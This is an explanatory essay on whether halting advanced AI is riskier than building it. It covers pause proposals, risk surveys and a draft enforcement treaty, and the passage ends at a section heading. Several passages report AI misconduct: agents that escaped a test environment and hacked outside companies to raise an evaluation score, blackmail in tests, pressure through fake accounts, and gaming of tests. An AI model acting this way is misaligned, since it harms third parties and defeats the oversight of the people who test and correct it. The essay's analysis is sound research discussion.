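# The risks of not building advanced AI: great-power war, totalitarian control and stagnation weighed against the risks of building it

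## The argument that not building advanced AI is dangerous too, and the options it compares

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers fear that building it will end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. They want governments to stop the work, for a while or for good. A common reply is that stopping is dangerous too. A world without advanced AI could still fall into a war between great powers, come under a totalitarian government that never loses power, or stagnate, and a worldwide prohibition might make some of these more likely.

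Critics of AI often liken its development to Russian roulette. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, prefers the case of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation the patient runs a small risk of dying each day, and the days add up. The operation carries a much larger risk of death at once, but success buys many healthy years. The patient can also wait, in case a more skilful surgeon turns up. Each part of the story has its counterpart. The daily danger stands for baseline risk, the yearly chance of catastrophe in a world without advanced AI. The danger on the operating table stands for AI risk, the chance that building advanced AI itself leads to catastrophe. The hope of a better surgeon stands for safety progress, the rate at which AI risk falls for each year of further work before launch. (Superintelligence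 is AI far beyond the human level. Bostrom draws no exact line between the two, because the argument runs the same way for both.)

People with different aims make this argument. The investor Peter Thiel fears that an authority strong enough to stop AI would be a tyranny. Bostrom cites a 2020 economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which humanity is passing through a "time of perils", advanced enough to build doomsday technology but still too poor to spend heavily on protection. In the model, faster growth can improve the odds of long-run survival even if it adds danger in the short run. Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology would deny people its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers. US President Donald Trump sees AI as a race with China that America has to win.

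They disagree on policy. Trump opposes any slowdown. Amodei wants a slower pace but not a stop. Bostrom favours moving fast until the technology is nearly ready and then pausing briefly, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". So someone can accept that not building advanced AI is dangerous and still want to slow down.

### The form of the comparison

The argument compares the chance of catastrophe if people build advanced AI with the chance if they don't. Both must cover the same period, which is easy to get wrong because people usually give AI risk as a single figure for the launch, but give baseline risk, the risk without advanced AI, as a yearly rate. A yearly risk r builds up over T years to 1 − (1 − r)^T. For illustration, a baseline risk of 0.2% a year amounts to about 2% over ten years and 18% over a hundred. Someone who puts AI risk at 10% can therefore make building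 AI look five times as dangerous as waiting by choosing the decade, or little more than half as dangerous by choosing the century.

The baseline risks also exist in a world that builds advanced AI. Wars remain possible until it is launched, and afterwards too unless it does something to prevent them. Bostrom expects that superintelligence, if it is aligned (pursues the aims its makers intended), could help governments avoid war and counter new bioweapons. He also allows that systems just short of that level could destabilise the world through autonomous weapons or the spread of bioweapons. Each danger therefore needs two estimates, one with advanced AI and one without. This matters most for lock-in, where a state of affairs, such as one regime's rule, can no longer be undone. A regime might achieve lock-in without advanced AI, but having it might make this easier.

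The comparison also has to account for differences between the outcomes. Extinction and a century of slow growth are both bad, but giving them equal weight when listing the risks of not building AI settles the question by how the risks are tallied. Slow growth counts as a catastrophe only if it is permanent or leaves people exposed to something worse.

Which outcomes matter also depends on whose good counts. On the person-affecting view, only the good of people who exist now counts, while the impersonal view also includes future people who may never exist. Bostrom's paper takes the person-affecting view throughout and leaves the impersonal view for later work. The 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes weigh heavily in the paper because everyone now alive will die under the baseline, whether or not humanity survives. On the impersonal view those deaths still matter, but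 the loss of all later generations matters far more. Bostrom notes that a 2003 paper found that even very long delays can be worthwhile on that view if they lower existential risk. A threshold of acceptable AI risk worked out for people alive today does not directly account for the survival of the species.

### Which halt?

"Not building" can mean anything from six weeks to forever. A halt, in the widest sense, is any deliberate stop to the development of more capable AI, whatever its length and whoever imposes it. A pause is a halt that is meant to end. A global ban is a halt that all major countries impose by law, with no fixed end. Pacing slows the growth of AI capability without stopping it. To estimate the effects of any of these, one needs to know:

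- its scope, which may take in only the largest training runs, or also chips and research
- its length
- who imposes it
- what ends it

In 2023 more than a thousand people signed an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's leading model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* lists Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, while Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman did not sign. In a debate later that year, forecasters and people worried about AI distinguished four kinds of halt.

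| Kind | What stops | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | The largest training runs, straight away | A fixed term, such as six months | The calendar |
| Surgical pause | The largest training runs, just before AI becomes dangerous | As long as the leader's head start allows | A rival about to catch up |
| Regulatory pause | The largest training runs, while smaller models and new uses of old ones go on | As long as it takes to set up a regulator and its tests | Rules in force, and systems that pass them |
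| Full stop | All development at the frontier, everywhere | No fixed term | A change of mind by governments |

Almost no one in the debate defended a simple pause. It would last six months, roughly the time companies spend preparing their next large model anyway. Worse, it could leave an overhang of compute (the calculation, and the chips that do it, used to train or run AI). Chips and methods would keep improving while the large training runs stopped, and companies could use all of that improvement in one jump when the pause ended. With gradual progress, engineers can find faults in weaker systems first. If only some countries or companies pause, they give up part of their lead, most likely to competitors who care less about safety.

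Supporters of a surgical pause answer these objections by proposing to stop later. Researchers learn more about controlling dangerous AI from models that are close to being dangerous, so a month's pause late in development should improve safety more than a month early on. How long a developer can pause depends on its lead. A developer two years ahead can stop for almost two years and still finish first. The weakness is that someone must know both how near the danger is and how far behind the rivals are. Supporters reply that both estimates should be cautious.

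A regulatory pause lasts until a required result is reached. David Manheim, who took part in the debate, proposed an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration that would approve small systems with little scrutiny and examine the most powerful ones closely. A strict enough agency could in practice stop the field for decades without anyone voting for that. A full stop to development appeals to people who expect AI to deceive its examiners, or to be dangerous even inside a regulator's test laboratory, since tests would then offer no protection. It is the hardest option to enforce, because better methods and cheaper chips keep reducing the amount of equipment a violator needs.

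These four differ mainly in length and in what ends them. Bostrom sorts halts by who imposes them, which brings out different dangers.

A leading developer can pause on its own, take extra precautions and resume when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive. It needs no new authority, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when the lead is gone. But the pause can't last long if the leading developers are close together, and Bostrom estimates the current gap at a few months.

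A government moratorium can last longer, even longer than it should. Bostrom worries that an exemption for national security would move the work from companies into the military, with less openness and more risk that someone uses AI to seize power. A moratorium is also easier to lift if officials adopted it for practical reasons than if a mass movement against AI won it.

An international prohibition could close the military loophole if it came with effective verification, the means by which parties check each other's compliance. But a ban covering every country would leave nowhere for development to resume, and Bostrom sees a greater chance that it becomes permanent or that the enforcement system develops into global totalitarianism. If enforcement is loose, the work continues in secret programmes and in the least cooperative states. Bostrom also describes a much smaller international halt,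 with very few of a global ban's properties, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a set time and let inspectors confirm that the biggest AI centres are idle.

Supporting a global ban does not imply that superintelligence should never be built. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known advocates of a ban, want a treaty of unlimited duration, but by Bostrom's reading they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

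### The proposals of 2026

Most of the proposals that drew attention in 2026 are near the mild end of this range, and they followed an accident at OpenAI. On 21 July the company disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on an evaluation. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

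A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The letter therefore counts only as preparation, because it sets no start date, duration or limits for a slowdown. This helps explain its wide support, since people could sign without agreeing that the time to slow down had come, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. By one count on the first day, the signatories included nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9%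 of Google's AI staff. The signatories said the obstacle is that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had already published "AI 2040: Plan A", an ambitious proposal for an international effort, and it followed the letter with tentative proposals for US regulation. Its *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. This definition is broad enough to include a rule that keeps everyone below some level for five years, which would be a pause for developers at that level.

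Amodei's essay of 12 September proposes three steps for pacing AI development. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability. The plan is meant to preserve the US lead, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei also backs limits on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

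Amodei's case for acting now is close to the case for a surgical pause. He argues that a slowdown in 2023 made little sense because the models at the time could neither deceive nor act coherently in the world. Studying them for alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn much more from current models.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind welcomed the plan, and Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Others objected to who was proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but asks why the industry should police itself, and notes that the company proposing the slowdown was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, suspected that the plan was an attempt to write rules that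 would hold back newer rivals, and told the companies they could be careful without anyone's permission.

Trump rejected the slowdown within two days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reported that he told journalists in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, in The Straits Times, gives his reasons: America leads China and should keep its lead, the fears are "a hoax", and strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it. Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, also dismissed the risks as overblown. Vice President JD Vance was milder and acknowledged that the technology carries risks, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. China's foreign ministry also criticised fear-driven calls to curb AI. The state-run Global Times, quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI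 Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the plan as a scheme to hold back China's development.

On 29 September, the White House signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but does not include a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Senator Bernie Sanders's bills would instead impose binding law, but The Straits Times describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI.

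On 30 November Amodei went further, both in print and in practice. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. This is a small example of a developer giving up some of its own lead. According to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, carried by WPXI, Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Those leads also limit how long any halt of this kind can last.

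*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) modelled the six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is so small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue during the delay. Outsiders also can't check the dates. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October.

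The legislation that Amodei proposed alongside the delay is stronger than the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but Amodei's proposals include blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. For a company at such a level, this is a regulatory pause. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful work can make the risks very small and objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

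OpenAI made a similar proposal on the same day. Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He shared Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a limit on capability would need a measure that companies can't get around unnoticed.

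### Charging one halt with the effects of another

The most common error in this debate is to argue for or against a short pause by citing the benefits or harms of a permanent ban. A worked example shows how much the two differ. It keeps the illustrative baseline risk of 0.2% a year and assumes that each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk, that advanced AI ends the baseline risk if its launch goes well, and that a ban, once in force, holds for the whole century. The chance of catastrophe over a hundred years is then as follows.

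| Choice | If AI risk starts at 10% | If AI risk starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Build at once | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Pause for two years, then build | 8.5% | 24.6% |
| Ban for the century | 18.1% | 18.1% |

In the left-hand column, a ban is more dangerous than building, as advocates of speed argue. A two-year pause is safer than building, because it adds about 0.4 percentage points of baseline risk but takes 1.9 points off AI risk. In the right-hand column, the ban is the safest option, and campaigners who apply the ban's 18% figure to the two-year pause overstate the pause's benefit by more than six points.

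Some of the harms usually attributed to halting AI development can't occur in full under the same halt. A compute overhang causes harm when a halt ends, so a halt that causes this harm can't also cause permanent stagnation. Enforcing a strict global ban might require a control apparatus strong enough to threaten freedom, but that concern is irrelevant to one company's decision to start a training run in January.

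An argument that uses the harms of a long halt against a short one should estimate how likely the short one is to become long. Bostrom takes this possibility seriously, since the people in charge may find reasons to postpone the launch each time the date arrives. With the numbers in the left-hand column, a two-year pause is better than building at once unless the chance that it becomes a century-long ban exceeds about 16%. Someone who thinks the chance is higher has an argument against the pause, but should give reasons for the estimate.

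Trump's reply to Amodei skipped this step. The United States could plausibly lose the race to China if it halted for a long time and China didn't, but Amodei had proposed outside evaluators, common standards and continued chip controls while training went on. Supporters of pacing can make the opposite mistake. Amodei may well be right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but that doesn't mean a delay of two or three days would bring the same benefits.

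## Estimating the danger of carrying on

Estimating the benefit of a halt requires two numbers about AI itself: the risk if developers launch advanced AI soon, and the share of that risk that a year of safety progress would remove. If either is small, a year's delay gains little. For example, if the risk is 1%, even a year that removes a tenth of it lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points. Researchers have surveyed opinion on AI risk many times, but the figures for safety progress in this debate are mostly assumptions.

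### Surveys and forecasts of AI risk

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. Of the about 20,000 people contacted, 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. Each participant got one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

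| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. But the median estimate for loss of control was twice the median for AI advances in general. Respondents were assigned questions at random, so the most likely explanation is the wording, together with people's habit of answering in round numbers.

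The means are about two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Someone who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, but anyone who suspects the highest answers are careless has a reason to prefer the median.

The survey's median of 5% did not come from campaigners, though many people suspect that those who were worried were keener to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's leader Katja Grace, says that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Participants who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. None of this shows that AI researchers are good at estimating the danger.

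The three questions also don't quite measure the risk of building advanced AI soon, which is the number needed for the comparison. They cover AI built next year, AI built after a fifty-year pause, and the possibility that no one builds it. In a fourth question, Grace and colleagues told participants to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate for the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was again 5%, with a mean of 9%. This question comes closer, but it still doesn't specify that the machines arrive soon.

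Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a 2022 forecasting tournament in which 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record at predicting geopolitical events) and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasts and discussion. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in the 2025 journal version of the survey paper, report that the median forecast of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among the superforecasters and 3% among the AI experts. The two groups did not converge, although they had months to persuade each other and an incentive to do so. Their figures are for extinction alone, which partly explains why they are lower than the 5% for extinction or disempowerment.

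The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel, whose experts are computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's survey of May and June 2026, in which members estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put it at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by then.

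That 10% is the closest estimate of AI risk under an early launch, but it measures the chance of a different event. It may be too high for an existential catastrophe, because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its members, or too low, because it leaves out a permanent loss of control in which few people die. The fivefold gap between the scenarios also needs careful interpretation. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes a known flaw in conditional forecasts: they don't isolate cause and effect. AI might be slow in 2030 because the technology proved difficult, and that world could differ in many ways from one where governments held back a workable technology.

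The answers depend even more on who is asked than on how these questions are worded. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in work on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. At a public event at Harvard, the median answer to a question adapted from the Grace survey was near 50%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference to who chose to attend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from effectively zero to 99.9%, the figure given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least worried, which may be because studying the subject makes people worry or because worried people study it more.

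*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the Grace question. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from much the same human writing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

How people are asked to give their answers can matter more than any of this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Those who had first seen example odds of unlikely events gave far lower numbers. AI researchers have more practice with numbers and may be steadier, but the difference between 5% and 8% is still too small to mean much.

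### The forecasters' record

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked every year, unlike forecasts of extinction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of them. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. This weakens the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast of extinction to the extent that it relied on advanced AI being far away. They may also have had other reasons, such as how hard it would be to kill everyone, which these results don't affect.

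People who worry about AI have a mixed record as well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right on a hard mathematics test (40%, against a result of 40.7%) and on open-ended machine-learning problems, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and 7 too high on a software one. They did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualized revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high within the year, which it did. The danger from AI is also an effect outside the laboratory,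 and even people who follow the field closely have predicted such effects poorly one year ahead.

### The white-box argument

The surveys can't settle the number, so the reasons behind the estimates matter more. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed pausing AI development in the 2023 debate, argues that AI systems are easier to control than people or animals because a neural network is a "white box".

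Parents can't see or adjust the connections in a child's brain, so they rely on example, reward and punishment. These crude methods work fairly well, and most people take on the values of their culture. The developers of a neural network can read and change all its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. During training, backpropagation calculates which small change to each weight would most improve the network's performance on the developers' chosen measure. Gradient descent makes these changes, and the cycle repeats until performance stops improving.

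Suppose a network has formed a secret plan to kill its makers. Gradient descent tends towards the simplest solution that scores well, and the plan does nothing for the network's score, so training should gradually remove it. A person can hide a desire for years because nothing edits the brain this way. Belrose adds that even the brain's simple reward circuits reliably produce empathy and parental feeling, so a developer with finer tools should do at least as well.

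One reply is that having access to a network's weights doesn't mean understanding them. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* grants that access is a reason for hope, but argues that slow progress in interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside networks, undermines that hope. Belrose can accept this, because gradient descent works whether or not anyone understands the weights.

A more serious problem is that gradient descent only changes what affects the score. A network that behaves well only while doing so serves its own aims earns the same score as one that shares its developers' aims. Belrose relies on the tendency of training to find simple solutions, and on the fact that language models have mostly kept behaving well in situations unlike their training. The argument depends on whether they will still do so when they can tell a test from real use and have the power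 to act.

Even a complete technical solution would leave some risk. *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* argues that competition and coordination failures could still lead to an AI takeover.

### The argument for near certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the same training process and come to the opposite conclusion. The argument of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has three main steps:

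1. Training rewards behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. Developers can't predict which motives a network will end up with, just as no one could have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream.
2. Most possible motives leave no room for people once something far more capable than people pursues them. Everyone dies as a side effect.
3. Engineers can only test their methods on AI that is too weak to kill everyone. The methods must then work at the first attempt on AI that is strong enough.

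Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, dispute the first and third steps. They run the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer, but their arguments can be judged separately from it. Natural selection works only on the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, and in this respect it is more like learning than evolution. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

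On the third step, Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between AI too weak to resist and AI that no one can stop. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off, yet it can't take over the world. AI systems will pass through a similar middle range, where developers can watch them fail and correct them. Defenders of the book answer that engineers learn from those failures only about AI that could not yet have won, so they still face a first real test. A gradual approach would make that last step smaller and let more of the earlier lessons carry over, but it would not remove the step.

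Other critics dispute the second step's reliance on counting. Networks that can't form a grammatical sentence vastly outnumber those that can, but training easily finds ones that can because it doesn't pick at random. The comparison supports the critics' objection only if developers can measure good motives as well as grammar, and at present they measure behaviour instead.

The three steps are plausible enough to make it reasonable to believe that the risk from AI is substantial. But an estimate of 95% requires the probabilities of the steps, each given the ones before it, to average more than 98%. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. Anyone who accepts their view of the first step will easily accept the other two, so most of the disagreement is about how predictably training shapes motives.

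### What real systems have shown

Barnett and colleagues' main complaint is that the book offers almost no evidence from existing AI. Its online supplement lists some cases, including models that resorted to blackmail in tests, cheated on coding tasks or fed users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that these failings are rare and very human rather than alien. Millions of people use AI daily without finding it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to models' friendly behaviour because developers trained them to show it. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would justify suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone.

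A theory compatible with both good and bad behaviour gains no support from either. This applies to the optimistic theory as well as the pessimistic one, because "AI will stay friendly when it is far stronger than us" and "AI will turn on us when it can" predict much the same behaviour from today's models. The lack of decisive evidence is a reason to distrust estimates of the danger near zero as well as those near 100%.

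The events of 2026 added evidence that Barnett and colleagues did not have. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI technology, as Erlandson recounts in The Boston Pilot. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* mentions another model that used fake accounts to pressure the human maintainer of a software project. It also relays the view that such conduct is closer to addiction than to deep misalignment, because the models had learned to chase success on a task and did not stop when they should have. System cards, in which developers report their tests of a new model, show in general terms that models mostly do as people ask, sometimes game their tests, and increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

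This counts against the white-box argument but does not refute it. Agents that break out of a test environment to get a better score are pursuing roughly what training rewarded, which fits Belrose's account of gradient descent. But the score was not what the developers wanted, and they failed to prevent the escape despite having full access to the weights.

The incidents also partly meet the demand for evidence. Barnett and colleagues themselves call reward hacking, the pursuit of a high score by unintended means, one of the most plausible future risks because it has precedents, which now include real intrusions into other companies' systems. The incidents still don't show a model that wants power for its own sake or works against people over a long period. OpenAI noticed the breach, disclosed it and paused training, which is the process of trial and correction that Barnett and colleagues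 rely on. That process worked here, but on a failure that everyone could survive. As models get better at recognising tests, good test results also become weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

### Whether a year of delay lowers the risk

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes the simplest case for delay in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that at each stage developers need enough time to make sure that the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity, and that they fail if they don't have it. This establishes that time can matter, but not how much an extra year would help.

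There is little evidence on how quickly further work would reduce the risk. In a toy model of a race between two countries, Carlsmith supposes that the risk of extinction is 50% if one country rushes ahead and 10% if neither does. The model includes no length of time. If each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, as in the worked example earlier, getting from 50% to 10% takes about fifteen years. If each year halves the risk, it takes a little over two years. The surveys don't rule out either rate.

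The 2026 panel's estimates give a rough idea of how much each year of delay reduces the risk. Its median estimate of the risk by 2100 falls from 10% in the rapid scenario to 2% in the slow one, and optimists and pessimists agreed that speed adds risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. The fall amounts to about 8% of the remaining risk per year if the slow scenario delays advanced AI by twenty years, or about 28% if the delay is five years. Both rates probably overstate safety progress, because the slow scenario includes cases where advanced AI doesn't arrive by 2100, which lowers the risk without any safety research.

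In 2023, AI researchers as a group showed no clear preference for delay. When Grace and colleagues asked them which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful for humanity, 35% chose slower, 38% faster and 27% the current speed. The researchers were weighing benefits as well as dangers, so their answers are weak evidence about safety progress alone.

It is easier to calculate how much safety progress would make a delay worthwhile. The table again uses a baseline risk of 0.2% a year and excludes any harm the halt itself might cause.

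| AI risk | Whose estimate | Share of AI risk that a one-year delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Superforecasters, 2022 | 53% |
| 3% | AI experts in the same tournament | 6.5% |
| 5% | AI researchers, 2023, median | 3.8% |
| 16.2% | AI researchers, 2023, mean | 1.0% |

These estimates cover different events and periods, so the thresholds are only approximate. Still, someone who accepts the researchers' figures needs to believe only that a year of work removes a few per cent of the danger, while someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure needs to believe that it removes more than half.

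Whether a year achieves that probably depends on which models researchers can study. Belrose notes that before 2020 safety researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on and worked largely on theory. By Belrose's account little of that theory proved useful, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares's organisation and long a centre of such work, has conceded failure. Researchers developed the methods that now make language models follow instructions after the models existed. Barnett and colleagues similarly argue that OpenAI's models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as the company released them, found their faults and corrected them.

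This history supports Amodei's claim that researchers learn more from a year with capable models than from a year with weak ones, but it is a single case without a control group. The field also gained people and money in those years, and no one can say how much of the improvement came from better models. It is also unclear whether this was the right kind of improvement. Making a chatbot obey instructions is a different task from controlling a system that could resist correction, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect little of the progress on the first to help with the second.

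More capable models could also speed up safety research by doing it. Carlsmith puts much hope in this because human safety researchers are few and slow, though he adds that AI researchers would need time too. If he is right, a one-year halt late in development could be worth several years of halting earlier. But most of the benefit would be lost if the halt kept safety researchers from using the best existing models as well as stopping training runs.

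## Judging whether a global ban could be enforced

A global ban lowers AI risk only while people obey it. The worked example in which a century-long ban left an 18% chance of catastrophe assumed that they would. The most detailed enforcement plan is a draft treaty that four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that the treaty would have been technically sufficient at the time, although no government was ready to sign it, and warn that further progress in AI could make it insufficient.

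### What the draft treaty requires

The United States and China would lead the coalition of signatories. They would at first be the only members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body under the council would organise inspections and update the limits. The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
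| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Developer reports code and data in advance, uses only listed methods, and needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, apart from exceptions such as medical AI or self-driving cars |
| Above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

The upper limit on training operations is low. Training GPT-4 took more than 10^25 operations, and according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about thirty models had passed that mark by 2025. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model known for its low training cost, used three times the permitted amount. Companies could keep running their existing models. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so they limit operations instead and set the number cautiously.

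Any group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s has to be in a registered facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Governments have 120 days to find and register these groups. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory onwards, and a factory they can't monitor has to stop making them. Inside the registered facilities, inspectors use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of the declared work to check for prohibited training, and chips must stay off if inspectors can't tell what they are doing.

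The draft also restricts research, though the case for this depends on how fast methods improve. A country that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days and request an inspection, which the host must allow within 24 hours of the Council's decision. Penalties start with sanctions and can escalate, as a last resort, to sabotage or military strikes against AI facilities. A country can leave on twelve months' notice but must first give up or disable its large groups of chips.

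This procedure has a gap where it matters most, between the United States and China. An inspection of a suspected site needs the consensus of the Executive Council, and so, as the draft stands, does a finding that someone has broken the treaty. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model these inspections, handles this better because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. Blocking an inspection would arouse suspicion, and the draft also has both powers run their own intelligence operations. Still, enforcement between them depends on what each can find out about the other and what it is prepared to do about it.

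### Finding the chips

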